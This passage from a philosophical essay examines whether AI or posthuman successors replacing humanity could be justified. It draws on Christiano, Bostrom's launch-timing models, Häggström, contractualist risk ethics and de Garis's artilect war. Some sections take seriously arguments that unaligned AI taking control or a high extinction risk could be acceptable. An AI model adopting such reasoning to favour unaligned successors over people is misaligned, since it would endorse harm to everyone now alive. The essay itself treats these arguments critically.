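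Even people who reject physicalism can dispute the step from the theory to the need for a living boundary. Bekkers and Ciaunica themselves discuss the biologist Michael Levin, who isn't a physicalist but thinks minds could exist in many materials. The comparison with storms does not settle much either. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculator does add, and the dispute is over whether experience is more like wetness or addition.

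Bekkers and Ciaunica also use "consciousness" in an unusual way. For them, being conscious means undergoing the process of life, and consciousness continues through dreamless sleep. A machine might lack consciousness in this sense and still feel pleasure or pain. They answer that any such feeling would be so unlike ours that it would need another name. The name hardly matters for the ethics of succession, because a machine that could suffer would have a life that could go badly for it.

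*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an online essay, gives a reason to think that consciousness is not rare. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, then consciousness has arisen at least twice, in brains with almost no shared structures. This is evidence against the idea that consciousness needs a human kind of brain, but not against Bekkers and Ciaunica's view, because octopuses are alive.

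Both positions therefore remain unrefuted. One is a set of informed guesses from a sympathetic sample, and the other is an argument based on contested metaphysics. Even someone who found the argument only slightly persuasive would have reason to think that an electronic successor might not be conscious.

### Whether conscious successors would live well

Shiller's engineer leaves misery out of the design. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey were less sure that real builders would. Asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, they leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds to have positive welfare overall, but reached no consensus. Optimists expected designers to aim for well-being, or the minds to modify themselves until they were happy. Pessimists expected companies to neglect the question of welfare, owners to mistreat their systems,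 and the training process itself to be painful. Most respondents also doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years, so the vast gains in some arguments for succession might be slow to arrive.

A successor indifferent to suffering could be as dangerous as a cruel one. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour effectively. A superintelligence that needed millions of worker machines might give them a capacity for pain for the same reason, and if it did not care about suffering, it would have no motive to look for a kinder method. Most of the minds in its world could then be unhappy even if the superintelligence itself were content.

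Efforts to protect humans might involve mistreating AI systems. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. Constant monitoring and a ready off switch may be sensible precautions with a tool, but they are a grim way to treat a person. Successors who had taken over would be free of these restraints, but humans would have to remove the restraints before they could know that doing so was safe.

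### Whether their aims would be worth pursuing

In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered machines that do not try to do what humans want. He separated two properties that are easy to confuse. A machine might deserve moral consideration because it can suffer, or it might want things that would be good to achieve. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later discussion of the essay, calls these properties moral patienthood and moral desirability. Cows, for example, deserve not to be tortured, but that is no reason to put them in charge of a country. Christiano fears that people who rightly ask for kindness towards machines will come to approve of whatever the machines choose to do, especially once companies can build systems that are better than humans at seeming human.

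People who welcome AI successors often compare them to children, but Christiano thinks it is just as accurate to compare them to corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread across the galaxy pursuing something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value. If it could feel, it might still meet Faggella's two criteria for a worthy successor, which are consciousness and the capacity to keep developing.

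Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has no value, a good successor must produce more than 90 per cent of the value that an aligned AI would. This standard is demanding, but Christiano applies it mostly to what an AI would do with the rest of the universe and sets aside what would happen to people on Earth. An AI could therefore meet this standard even if it would be catastrophic for everyone now alive.

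Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would meet the standard, such as a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of the Earth. Before giving it control, humans could test whether its members would hand control to another civilisation in the same position. He appeals to the golden rule, since we would want strangers with power over us to be equally generous. He admits the plan is impractical and sounds insane. A reader objected that if we trust such beings because we expect them to share much of what we value, they are in effect aligned. The objection seems right, and it leaves open whether much stranger beings could be good successors.

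When Christiano forced himself to guess, he estimated that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it. He added that further thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more hopeful. It argues that because AI systems are trained largely on human writing, even a system that did not share our preferences would probably have absorbed many of our ideas about what is valuable. Odd goals need not worry a utilitarian, because a machine's desire for a paperclip is no less noble than a man's desire for a luxury watch, and either may feel satisfaction on getting what it wants. Human preferences also do not reliably favour the greatest total happiness. Most people, for example, would rather keep a forest wild than cover it with data centres full of contented minds.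 The paper therefore concludes that, on the total view, aligning AI with human preferences is plausibly about neutral, although it is clearly good for humans.

The point about watches is fair if satisfaction is all that matters and the machine feels some, but neither follows from the machine having goals. It could pursue paperclips without feeling anything, or out of a craving that no number of paperclips relieved. Christiano told a reader that if conscious beings were created as a by-product of an AI's goals, they would probably not add much value, because nobody would be trying to make their lives good. Factory farming gives some support to his pessimism, since farmers have bred billions of conscious animals for food rather than for the animals' own good.

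Human preferences may not be the right standard either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad find it "far from obvious" that we should align AI with human preferences, noting that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. A successor that disagreed with us might be right, or it might have worthless aims, and we would need some way to tell which.

### Judging posthumans before they exist

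The philosopher David Roden argues in *Posthuman Life* (2014) that it may be impossible to know in advance whether posthumans would be conscious or good. He defines posthumans by their independence rather than their abilities. Humans live within a wide network that includes their tools, institutions and domestic animals. Under Roden's disconnection thesis, a descendant of this network, biological or artificial, becomes posthuman when technical change allows it to break away and pursue its own ends outside the network. A program that runs a power station, however clever, is not posthuman as long as it works only as part of a human system.

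This definition leaves almost everything about posthumans open. According to Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Roden raises the possibility that posthuman experience would be incommensurable with ours, so that we could not imagine it. We then could not judge the value of posthuman lives beforehand. Roden concludes that people who want to judge it would have to make posthumans or become posthuman themselves, and that an interest in the answer gives us some reason to try.

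The experiment might be impossible to contain. Scientists could study a mind that stayed under their control, but it would not yet have disconnected, and its behaviour in the laboratory might be a poor guide to what it would do afterwards. They would have to release it to learn what they wanted to know, and curiosity does not entitle them to expose everyone else to the risk.

The bioethicist Søren Holm also doubts that we can use human standards to judge whether a posthuman future would be better. Vaccari uses a similar doubt to attack the claim that we should become posthuman because posthuman lives would be better than ours. He argues that to prefer one life to another, we must be able to compare them by values that we hold or could come to hold. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still choose it sensibly, because she knows that she likes flying and doesn't mind danger. But posthumanity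 would result from countless choices by people with different values, each altering what the next generation valued. Vaccari argues that because nobody can predict where that would lead, it can't give us a reason to become posthuman.

He also denies that greater abilities make for better lives. Parents might give their son a genius for mathematics and find that he prefers beer and soap operas. A woman with exceptional empathy could become a fine social worker or use her empathy to cheat pensioners.

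Bostrom has another answer to the charge that posthuman values would be alien to us. He argues that something may already be among our values if we would value it once we were fully acquainted with it, just as a music lover may be disposed to love a Mass he has never heard. Agar replied that the same reasoning would cover pleasures we have no reason to want for our children, such as the delight that posthumans with a keen sense of smell might take in dog excrement. Bostrom's idea is plausible for music, where we have some notion of what we are missing, but it offers little guidance on experiences we have no notion of.

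Vaccari's slogan is too strong as a general rule. Parents have good reasons to have a child even though they never know how the child will turn out. However, they know a great deal about how human lives usually go, and nobody has comparable knowledge of successors. Vaccari thinks that ignorance also defeats the argument of those who reject enhancement because they foresee a dreadful posthuman future. That is fair for enhancement, but if creating successors meant losing humanity, our ignorance would be mostly about the successors, because we know fairly well what we would lose.

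### How likely a good outcome would have to be

Suppose someone chooses whatever has the highest expected value. They value humanity's future at 1, and a successor future at 3 if the successors are conscious and well off, or 0 otherwise. If the first outcome has probability *p*, replacement has an expected value of 3*p*, which is more than 1 only if *p* is greater than one third.

If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the successors' lives are as bad as the good ones would be good, replacement is worth 3*p* − 0.3, so *p* must exceed 1.3/3, or about 43 per cent. In general, if a good successor future is worth *V* and a bad one worth −*V* has probability *q*, then *p* must exceed 1/*V* + *q*.

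| Assumptions | Chance of a good outcome must exceed |
|---|---|
| Worth 3 if good, otherwise nothing | 33.3% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of equally bad lives | 43.3% |
| The same, with suffering counting double | 53.3% |
| Worth 1,000 if good, with a 10% chance of equally bad lives | 10.1% |

Modest doubts add up quickly. Someone who thinks it 70 per cent likely that the successors would be conscious, and 60 per cent likely that they would live well if they were, should put the chance of a good outcome at 42 per cent. That is enough if the worst possible result is nothing, but not if there is a 10 per cent chance of misery. A reader more than two-thirds convinced by Bekkers and Ciaunica must put the chance of a good outcome from electronic successors below one third. The survey's 73 per cent does not apply here, because it is the chance that anyone ever creates a digital mind.

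In the last row of the table, the promised future is so large that the value of humanity barely affects the result, and replacement looks worthwhile whenever good lives are slightly more likely than terrible ones. Few people would accept this as a reason to end the species. They can reject it without disputing the arithmetic, because the calculation assumes that it is acceptable to bet the whole human future at favourable odds. The calculation also leaves out deaths, so it applies at most to a peaceful succession.

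### The case for waiting

Even if replacing humanity would be better than keeping it forever, replacing it now may not be better than waiting. People who wait can still create successors later, but they couldn't reverse their own extinction. The successors might keep our DNA and bring the species back, but only if they wanted to.

Suppose humanity's own future is worth 1, and a successor future has a 50 per cent chance of being worth 3, a 10 per cent chance of being worth −3, and a 40 per cent chance of being worth nothing. Replacing humanity now has an expected value of 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, so it passes the test. But if people wait until they know which successor future they would get, they can go ahead only if it is the good one. Half the time they get 3, and otherwise they keep their own future, so the expected value is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay destroys more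 than 40 per cent of this expected value.

Christiano reasons similarly. Even if he knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, he would strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would leave humans free to think for longer before doing anything irreversible. On the interview series The Trajectory, Joe Carlsmith pictured a worthy successor as a civilisation guided towards greater wisdom, not as a single entity. AI would provide tools that might help people think more clearly and become better philosophers. If that works, later generations would be better placed than we are to judge what should succeed them.

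The usual reply is that delay is harmful too. People now alive may die before anyone finds a cure for ageing, though that is a reason to speed up medical research rather than the replacement of humans. A nuclear war or a pandemic could also end humanity before it had created any successors. If the risk of this were 0.5 per cent a year, waiting a century would lose about 39 per cent of the expected value, which in the example would cancel nearly all the benefit. At 0.1 per cent a year, the loss would be under 10 per cent. So the reply is a serious objection if the annual risk is high, but a high risk would also be a reason to reduce it directly.

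Caviola and Saad asked respondents about a moratorium until 2040 on creating digital minds. Opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that a ban would delay work on safeguards and that the first digital minds would arrive when more was at stake.

Waiting is also worth less if people learn nothing from it. Research on consciousness might settle whether a given machine could feel, and experiments with a few digital minds might show whether they were happy, without humans giving up control of the planet. Experimenters would have obligations to these minds, because deleting a conscious one at the end of a trial could amount to killing it. But if Roden is right that only disconnected posthumans could reveal what their lives are worth, a century of careful study might leave our successors' value as uncertain as it is today.

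## Exposing people to a risk of death for the sake of posthumans

About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. Governments could prevent nearly all of these deaths by banning motor vehicles. Hardly anyone wants a ban, even though drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Valuing human life therefore can't mean refusing to expose anyone to a risk of death.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that people who judge acts by duties and rights can hardly oppose developing AGI without hypocrisy, since they endanger others whenever they drive to work. He is right that an act is not wrong merely because it endangers others. But a critic can accept driving and still object to a risk that is much larger, or that does not benefit the people exposed to it.

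In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would decline. Häggström would not object if the chance were 10⁻³⁰, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. It is harder to decide where between these figures a risk becomes unacceptable, and what else matters besides its size.

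### Expected value

To find the expected value of a choice, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström gives this figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can produce absurd results. Bostrom has estimated, conservatively, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Counting those lives, the same chance means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. On some of Bostrom's larger estimates, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance means an expected loss of trillions of lives, which would make it irresponsible even to cross the street.

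A risk of 1 per cent is not tiny in this sense, since surgeons and insurers deal with such risks all the time. Using expected value here is a problem because it does not account for who bears the risk and who benefits. Exposing a thousand villagers to a risk for the sake of their own clean water can have the same expected value as exposing them to it for the sake of somebody else's.

The stated probability may also be wrong. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson points out that for everyone except the experts, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the main part of the danger. Suppose engineers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that their reasoning is flawed and the true figure is 20 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per cent, nearly three times their estimate.

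### Rights against risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. If any chance is enough, drivers violate the rights of everyone they pass. If the chance must exceed some limit, we need to know the limit. According to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive one, and a fixed limit would be implausible because it would ignore the benefits of taking the risk. For example, an ambulance driver may speed past pedestrians in a way that a teenager racing his friends may not.

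Nozick also considered allowing people to impose risks if they compensated those they harmed. This rule is reasonable for minor property damage, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that we have a right not to be put at risk, in addition to our right not to be harmed. On a view like hers, a man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger has acted very badly, but if the gun doesn't fire, he may not have violated her rights. This view is awkward when everyone is at risk, because people's rights would be violated only if the catastrophe happened, and by then no one would be left to enforce them.

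Many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk, but Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, notes that attempts to spell it out run into notorious puzzles. He suggests looking more closely at the nature of risk. We can judge a risk by how probable the harm is or by how abnormal events would have to be for it to occur. A careful driver kills someone only if something goes wrong, such as the brakes failing. Someone who fires a revolver with one bullet in a thousand chambers at his neighbour could kill her without anything going wrong. Launching a superintelligence would resemble careful driving if its builders understood it so well that only a malfunction could make it lethal. If they didn't know what its goals would be, launching it would be more like firing the revolver.

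Hansson has proposed a condition that explains much of what we think about driving. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A pedestrian puts up with traffic, and in return she can take a bus, call an ambulance and drive a car herself, which exposes others to much the same risks as they impose on her.

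A superintelligence that cured ageing might work to everyone's advantage. But it would be harder to call this a fair exchange, because a few laboratories would impose the risk on billions of people who imposed no comparable risk on them. If only newly created posthumans benefited, the project would fail Hansson's condition, however small the risk.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. In the usual version, they compare the complaints of individuals and do not add them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. Risk makes this comparison harder, because a person's complaint could be about the chance of harm she faced beforehand (ex ante) or about what happened to her (ex post).

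Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante approach. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, independently of the others.
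- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names we know.

On the ex post approach, Vaccine 1 is best. With Vaccine 2, some children will almost certainly die, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. On the ex ante approach, Vaccine 2 is best, because a 0.1 per cent chance of death gives a child a much weaker complaint than certain paralysis does. Vaccine 3 is worst on this approach, because each of the 1,000 faces certain death.

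Frick supports this by considering one child at a time. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10 to Ann, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, while Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Afterwards we could tell each family that we had done what was best for their child, given what we knew.

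Rüger rejects this argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must let the villain shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at all the others, where flying debris will disfigure the 25 hostages and reduce the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's approach favours letting Zeta die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make any difference, and he thinks the ex ante approach has added up small harms after all, which contractualists are supposed to avoid.

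*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) explains that the ex post approach makes most public policy hard to justify, since almost any large policy will lead to somebody's death, whereas a fully ex ante approach may turn into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This seems sensible, though it leaves open how much weight each should get.

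### A 1 per cent chance that everyone dies

Suppose that a project to create posthumans has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying. We can compare this gamble with two ways of killing exactly 80 million people.

| Case | Expected deaths | Risk to each person | Chance that anyone dies | Chance that everyone dies |
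|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing 80 million named people | 80 million | 100% for the victims, 0% for others | 100% | 0% |
| Killing 80 million people chosen by lot | 80 million | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| The gamble | 80 million | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If we count only expected deaths, all three are equally bad. Someone who gives extra weight to humanity's long future will think the gamble is the worst, because only it could end that future. But someone thinking of her own family may prefer the gamble to the lottery. In the lottery, a woman with four close relatives has about a 4 per cent chance of losing at least one of them. In the gamble, she has a 1 per cent chance of losing them all, but she would die too and so would not grieve for them.

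The ex ante approach can rule out killing named people, but it treats the lottery and the gamble alike, because each person faces a 1 per cent risk in both. So if the project's benefits to each person were large enough, the approach would permit a government to kill 80 million citizens by lot, which is Rüger's objection on a larger scale.

An ex post contractualist has a different difficulty, because the gamble will probably leave nobody with a complaint. If she discounts complaints by the chance that anybody will ever have them, she seems committed to the implausible view that the gamble is much less objectionable than a road network, which is almost certain to kill someone. If she doesn't discount them at all, she has to forbid nearly everything, which is also implausible.

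A believer in rights can draw the distinctions more naturally. The organisers of the lottery would be certain to kill 80 million people, even if they didn't know which ones, and would violate each victim's right to life. The builders in the gamble would probably kill nobody, so their act is less bad. But they would still impose on each person about 67 times the annual risk of dying on the roads. A neighbour who secretly exposed one family to a 1 per cent chance of death for his research would belong in prison.

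Some people accept risks of this size. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Aaronson calls the highest chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new system separately. If every release of a powerful model carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

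### Who gains from taking the risk

Whether the risk is reasonable for a particular person depends on what she stands to gain. Suppose she has 40 years left, and success would raise this to *L* years while failure would kill her at once. If *p* is the chance of failure, her life expectancy if the project goes ahead is (1 − *p*)*L*. This is more than 40 only if *p* is less than 1 − 40/*L*. For someone with *R* years left, the threshold is 1 − *R*/*L*.

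| Years left without the project | Years left if it succeeds | Break-even risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 90% |
| 40 | 60 | 33.3% |
| 40 | 50 | 20% |
| 40 | 40 | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | 90% |

A 1 per cent risk of death is worth taking for someone with 40 years left to live if success would add about five months to her life, but the taxi driver offered only five minutes.

If only newly created posthumans gain, *L* stays at 40 and the break-even risk is zero. An existing person then has no self-interested reason to accept any risk. In this respect, a project to create successors differs greatly from a project to make existing people posthuman, even if their laboratories look the same and use the same machine.

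Averages can hide who benefits. If success gave one person in ten 400 years and left everyone else with 40, the average would rise to 76 years, and people would break even on average at a risk of death of about 47 per cent. But a woman who knew she could never afford the treatment would still break even at zero. Anyone who tells her that the risk is good for people on average is asking her to risk her life so that others can live longer.

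The formula also assumes that she cares only about her own expected years and values each of them equally. Many people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and would need a much larger gain to accept even a modest risk. Parents may care more about their children's survival than about living to 400.

### Bostrom's case for launching early

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to the whole world. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence is not safe either. A 1 per cent risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is fewer than occur in 16 months at the current rate.

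In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That chance is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. People who lived that long in good health would be posthuman by Bostrom's criterion. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

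He also accounts for quality of life. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it, launching is better when the risk is below 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀). If life is twice as good after the launch, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years and quality of life stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 33.3 per cent.

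Another option is to delay the launch. In a second model, safety research gradually reduces the risk, but people keep dying while they wait. Suppose that the risk is 1 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's delay would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, while about 2.5 per cent of people would die in the meantime. Immediate launch therefore gives the highest life expectancy. If the risk started at 50 per cent, a year's delay would lower it by five percentage points, and it would be best to wait 9.4 years.

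Bostrom's formula implies that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks, about 0.105 a year when research cuts it by a tenth each year. In this example the threshold is about 19 per cent, so even the patient course ends with a gamble of that size on everyone's life.

If people care 3 per cent less about each year than about the one before, the best delay in the same example rises to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. Bostrom then supposes that research becomes much more productive once engineers have the finished system to study. In many versions of this model, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

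A man with terminal cancer can't wait as long for a safer launch as a healthy teenager can. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off favours speed. He considers the contrary view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour the young and justify longer delays. He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, and a rejuvenated person of 90 might have as much to live for as anyone.

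In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He sets aside future generations, digital minds with moral status, and exotic possibilities such as our living in a simulation. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving research into secret military programmes, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note to the online version, he adds that a planned analysis from the impersonal standpoint "might never get done".

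### Objections to the surgery comparison

Häggström is appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying he was only exploring one perspective. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis before one that covers future generations. It is unfair to blame a paper for not covering every question, but anyone who uses Bostrom's numbers to decide policy has to answer the questions he leaves out.

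Häggström makes a better point about preferences. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would find the question mad, and few would say 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. Bostrom does model people who value each extra year less than the one before, but they still care mainly about their own lifespans. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that the public misunderstands its own interests, and he objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

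The comparison with surgery is also weak because a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed launch would kill her grandchildren too. As Bostrom says, every individual is mortal, but humanity is not terminally ill. Bostrom allows that a patient might postpone an operation in the hope of a safer method. He also grants that if we could foresee the rate of age-related decline falling by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, because most of us could expect to be alive then.

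The simple model also doesn't distinguish a chance that everyone dies from the certain death of a fraction of the population. In a footnote, Bostrom says that we could take the risk to be the expected fraction of the population that dies. The 97 per cent threshold would then allow the certain death of 96 people in every 100, chosen at random, so that the other four could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. This shows that raising average life expectancy is not enough to make a risk acceptable, although the heading of Bostrom's table calls these thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk".

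The 97 per cent figure should therefore carry little weight. But the argument has force at low levels of risk, if the benefits would reach nearly everyone. People who would refuse a 1 per cent risk in return for centuries of healthy life owe an explanation to someone who will otherwise die next year. Their best explanation is probably that she may accept the risk for herself but not on behalf of people with more to lose.

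### The argument from an enormous future

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that our galactic neighbourhood could support so many people that every second's delay in settling it loses at least a hundred trillion potential lives. He still concluded that, for a utilitarian, developing technology safely matters much more than developing it quickly.

Suppose that the future could last a billion years and each year would be equally valuable. Each year of delay would then lose one billionth of the total value, while reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would gain one hundredth of it. The reduction would therefore be worth any delay shorter than 10 million years. Bostrom (2026) acknowledges that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint if they reduce existential risk.

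His two papers are consistent. In 2003 he already said that utilitarians who care only about existing people should accept a modified version of his conclusion. Existing people will die long before a 10-million-year delay is over, which gives them a reason to hurry that doesn't apply to the future as a whole. But someone who wants to risk human lives *for the sake of posthumans* usually appeals to the huge number of future beings, which is a reason for patience. It would be inconsistent to justify the danger by their number and the rush by the shortness of our own lives.

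However, the argument from an enormous future gives only weak support for protecting existing humans. On Bostrom's figure, the potential lives lost in less than a ten-thousandth of a second of delay outnumber everyone now alive. If successors could settle the galaxy whether or not we survived, our deaths would hardly affect the total number of lives. The argument supports protecting the value of the long-term future, and whether that requires protecting us depends on how good our successors would be.

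Häggström sees much merit in longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, but he now considers it an impractical detour in arguments about AI. If an AI system might kill everyone by 2030, the people it might kill are reason enough to be careful.

### De Garis and the war over artilects

Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2005) is about deaths on a scale that most advocates of posthumanity prefer not to discuss. De Garis expected humanity to split over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines trillions of times more capable than humans. "Cosmists" would see creating these godlike beings as humanity's destiny and think the survival of one primitive species unimportant by comparison. "Terrans" would argue that the only way to be sure artilects never exterminate us is never to build them.

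De Garis predicted that Terrans would eventually attack Cosmists while they still could, because they would think it better to kill millions than to risk the extinction of billions. Cosmists would foresee the attack and arm themselves. He expected billions of deaths, extrapolating from the growing death tolls of earlier wars to the weapons of the late twenty-first century. He was openly torn, but in the end he sided with the Cosmists.

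His forecast is speculative, since a trend in death tolls is a poor guide to future wars and people have often disagreed about technology without exterminating each other. His candour about what he would be willing to give up is still useful. If artilects were trillions of times more valuable than humans, simply adding up value would favour building them even if the war killed everyone except a few Cosmists. But superior intelligence doesn't establish superior value, and the machines might not even be conscious.

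The project also fails the other tests. Most of the people killed would have gained nothing from artilects, so their break-even risk was zero, and nobody could present the war to them as part of a fair exchange. Frick's approach gives the same result, because a Terran who faced a large chance of death for no benefit would have a very strong complaint beforehand.

Cosmists who went ahead despite foreseeing a war that they could have prevented by waiting would bear much of the responsibility for it, even if the Terrans started it. A Cosmist might blame the Terrans, and would be right if they murdered harmless people merely for having unusual children. But people who attack a laboratory because it is about to expose them to a serious risk of extinction have a much better excuse. Whether their attack would be justified depends on how great and certain the danger is, and on whether they could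 stop it peacefully.

### Intended and foreseen deaths

The builders of a dangerous machine can usually say that they don't want anyone to die, and this matters morally. A sniper who shoots at a distant stranger with only a 1 per cent chance of killing her is attempting murder, because his plan succeeds only if she dies. A builder who exposes her to the same risk while trying to cure ageing is not attempting murder, because he would be delighted if the machine harmed nobody.

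But not intending to kill anyone doesn't make a risk acceptable. We punish drunk drivers for the risk they take, even though they don't intend to hit anyone. The doctrine of double effect still requires a proportionately serious reason for taking the risk, and most versions also require trying to minimize deaths. Someone building posthumans who could halve the risk by waiting a year, but went ahead to beat a competitor, would meet neither condition.

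The excuse that nobody's death is intended becomes weaker as death becomes more probable. Someone who burns down an occupied hotel for the insurance money may sincerely hope that all the guests escape, but few people would think much better of him for it. At a 97 per cent risk of extinction, good intentions would excuse the builders of posthumans about as little. The higher the risk, the more its justification depends on what the people exposed to it would gain, and people who will be replaced by posthumans gain nothing.

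If the plan were to clear humans off the land so that successors could use it, or to kill the Terrans before they could object, the planners would intend the deaths as a means to their end, not merely accept them as a side effect, even if they regretted them. They would be like a surgeon who kills one patient for tissue to treat another, rather than like drivers or ordinary surgeons, however good the posthumans they hoped to create.

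## Consent and the authority to decide

Häggström's complaint that Bostrom never mentions consent is serious, because consent can make an otherwise gravely wrong act permissible. Cutting open an unwilling patient is assault, even if the same operation, with the same dangers, would be treatment if she agreed to it. But nobody can consent on behalf of everyone else. As the danger from making posthumans spreads from a volunteer to her children, her neighbours and finally the whole world, it becomes harder to find anyone who could give permission.

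### An adult who risks only her own life

Suppose a healthy woman of 50 volunteers to have fetal neurons grafted into her neocortex. She knows the operation might kill her, she is under no pressure, and nobody else is in danger. Walker sees her choice as a natural extension of the right to do as one likes with one's own body, a right some people already use to defend cosmetic surgery. If the graft went horribly wrong, the surgeons could at least say that she had very much wanted it.

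Some codes of research ethics require more than consent. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, also forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable the subject, except perhaps when the doctors also experiment on themselves. A volunteer needs a surgeon to operate on her. Her consent means she has no complaint against the surgeon, but he still needs a good reason to think the experiment worth doing. This requirement may seem paternalistic, since we let people climb dangerous mountains for lesser reasons, but a climber doesn't need someone else to carry out the dangerous act.

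A volunteer's consent to becoming posthuman still has some value even though she can't know what being posthuman is like. Test pilots fly aircraft that nobody has flown before, and they can agree to an unknown danger as long as they know it is unknown.

### Whether the volunteer would survive the change

The identity objection is more troubling because it raises doubts about what she is agreeing to. Walker states it in terms of rights.

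1. My right over my own body covers only what happens to me.
2. A radical enough change would end my existence and put a new person in my place.
3. Therefore, my right over my own body does not cover such a change.

He illustrates ceasing to exist with the example of someone who wishes to become a bacterium. A laboratory might build an enormous bacterium out of all her molecules, but she would no longer exist. If becoming posthuman is like this, the most that someone who chooses it can consent to is her own death.

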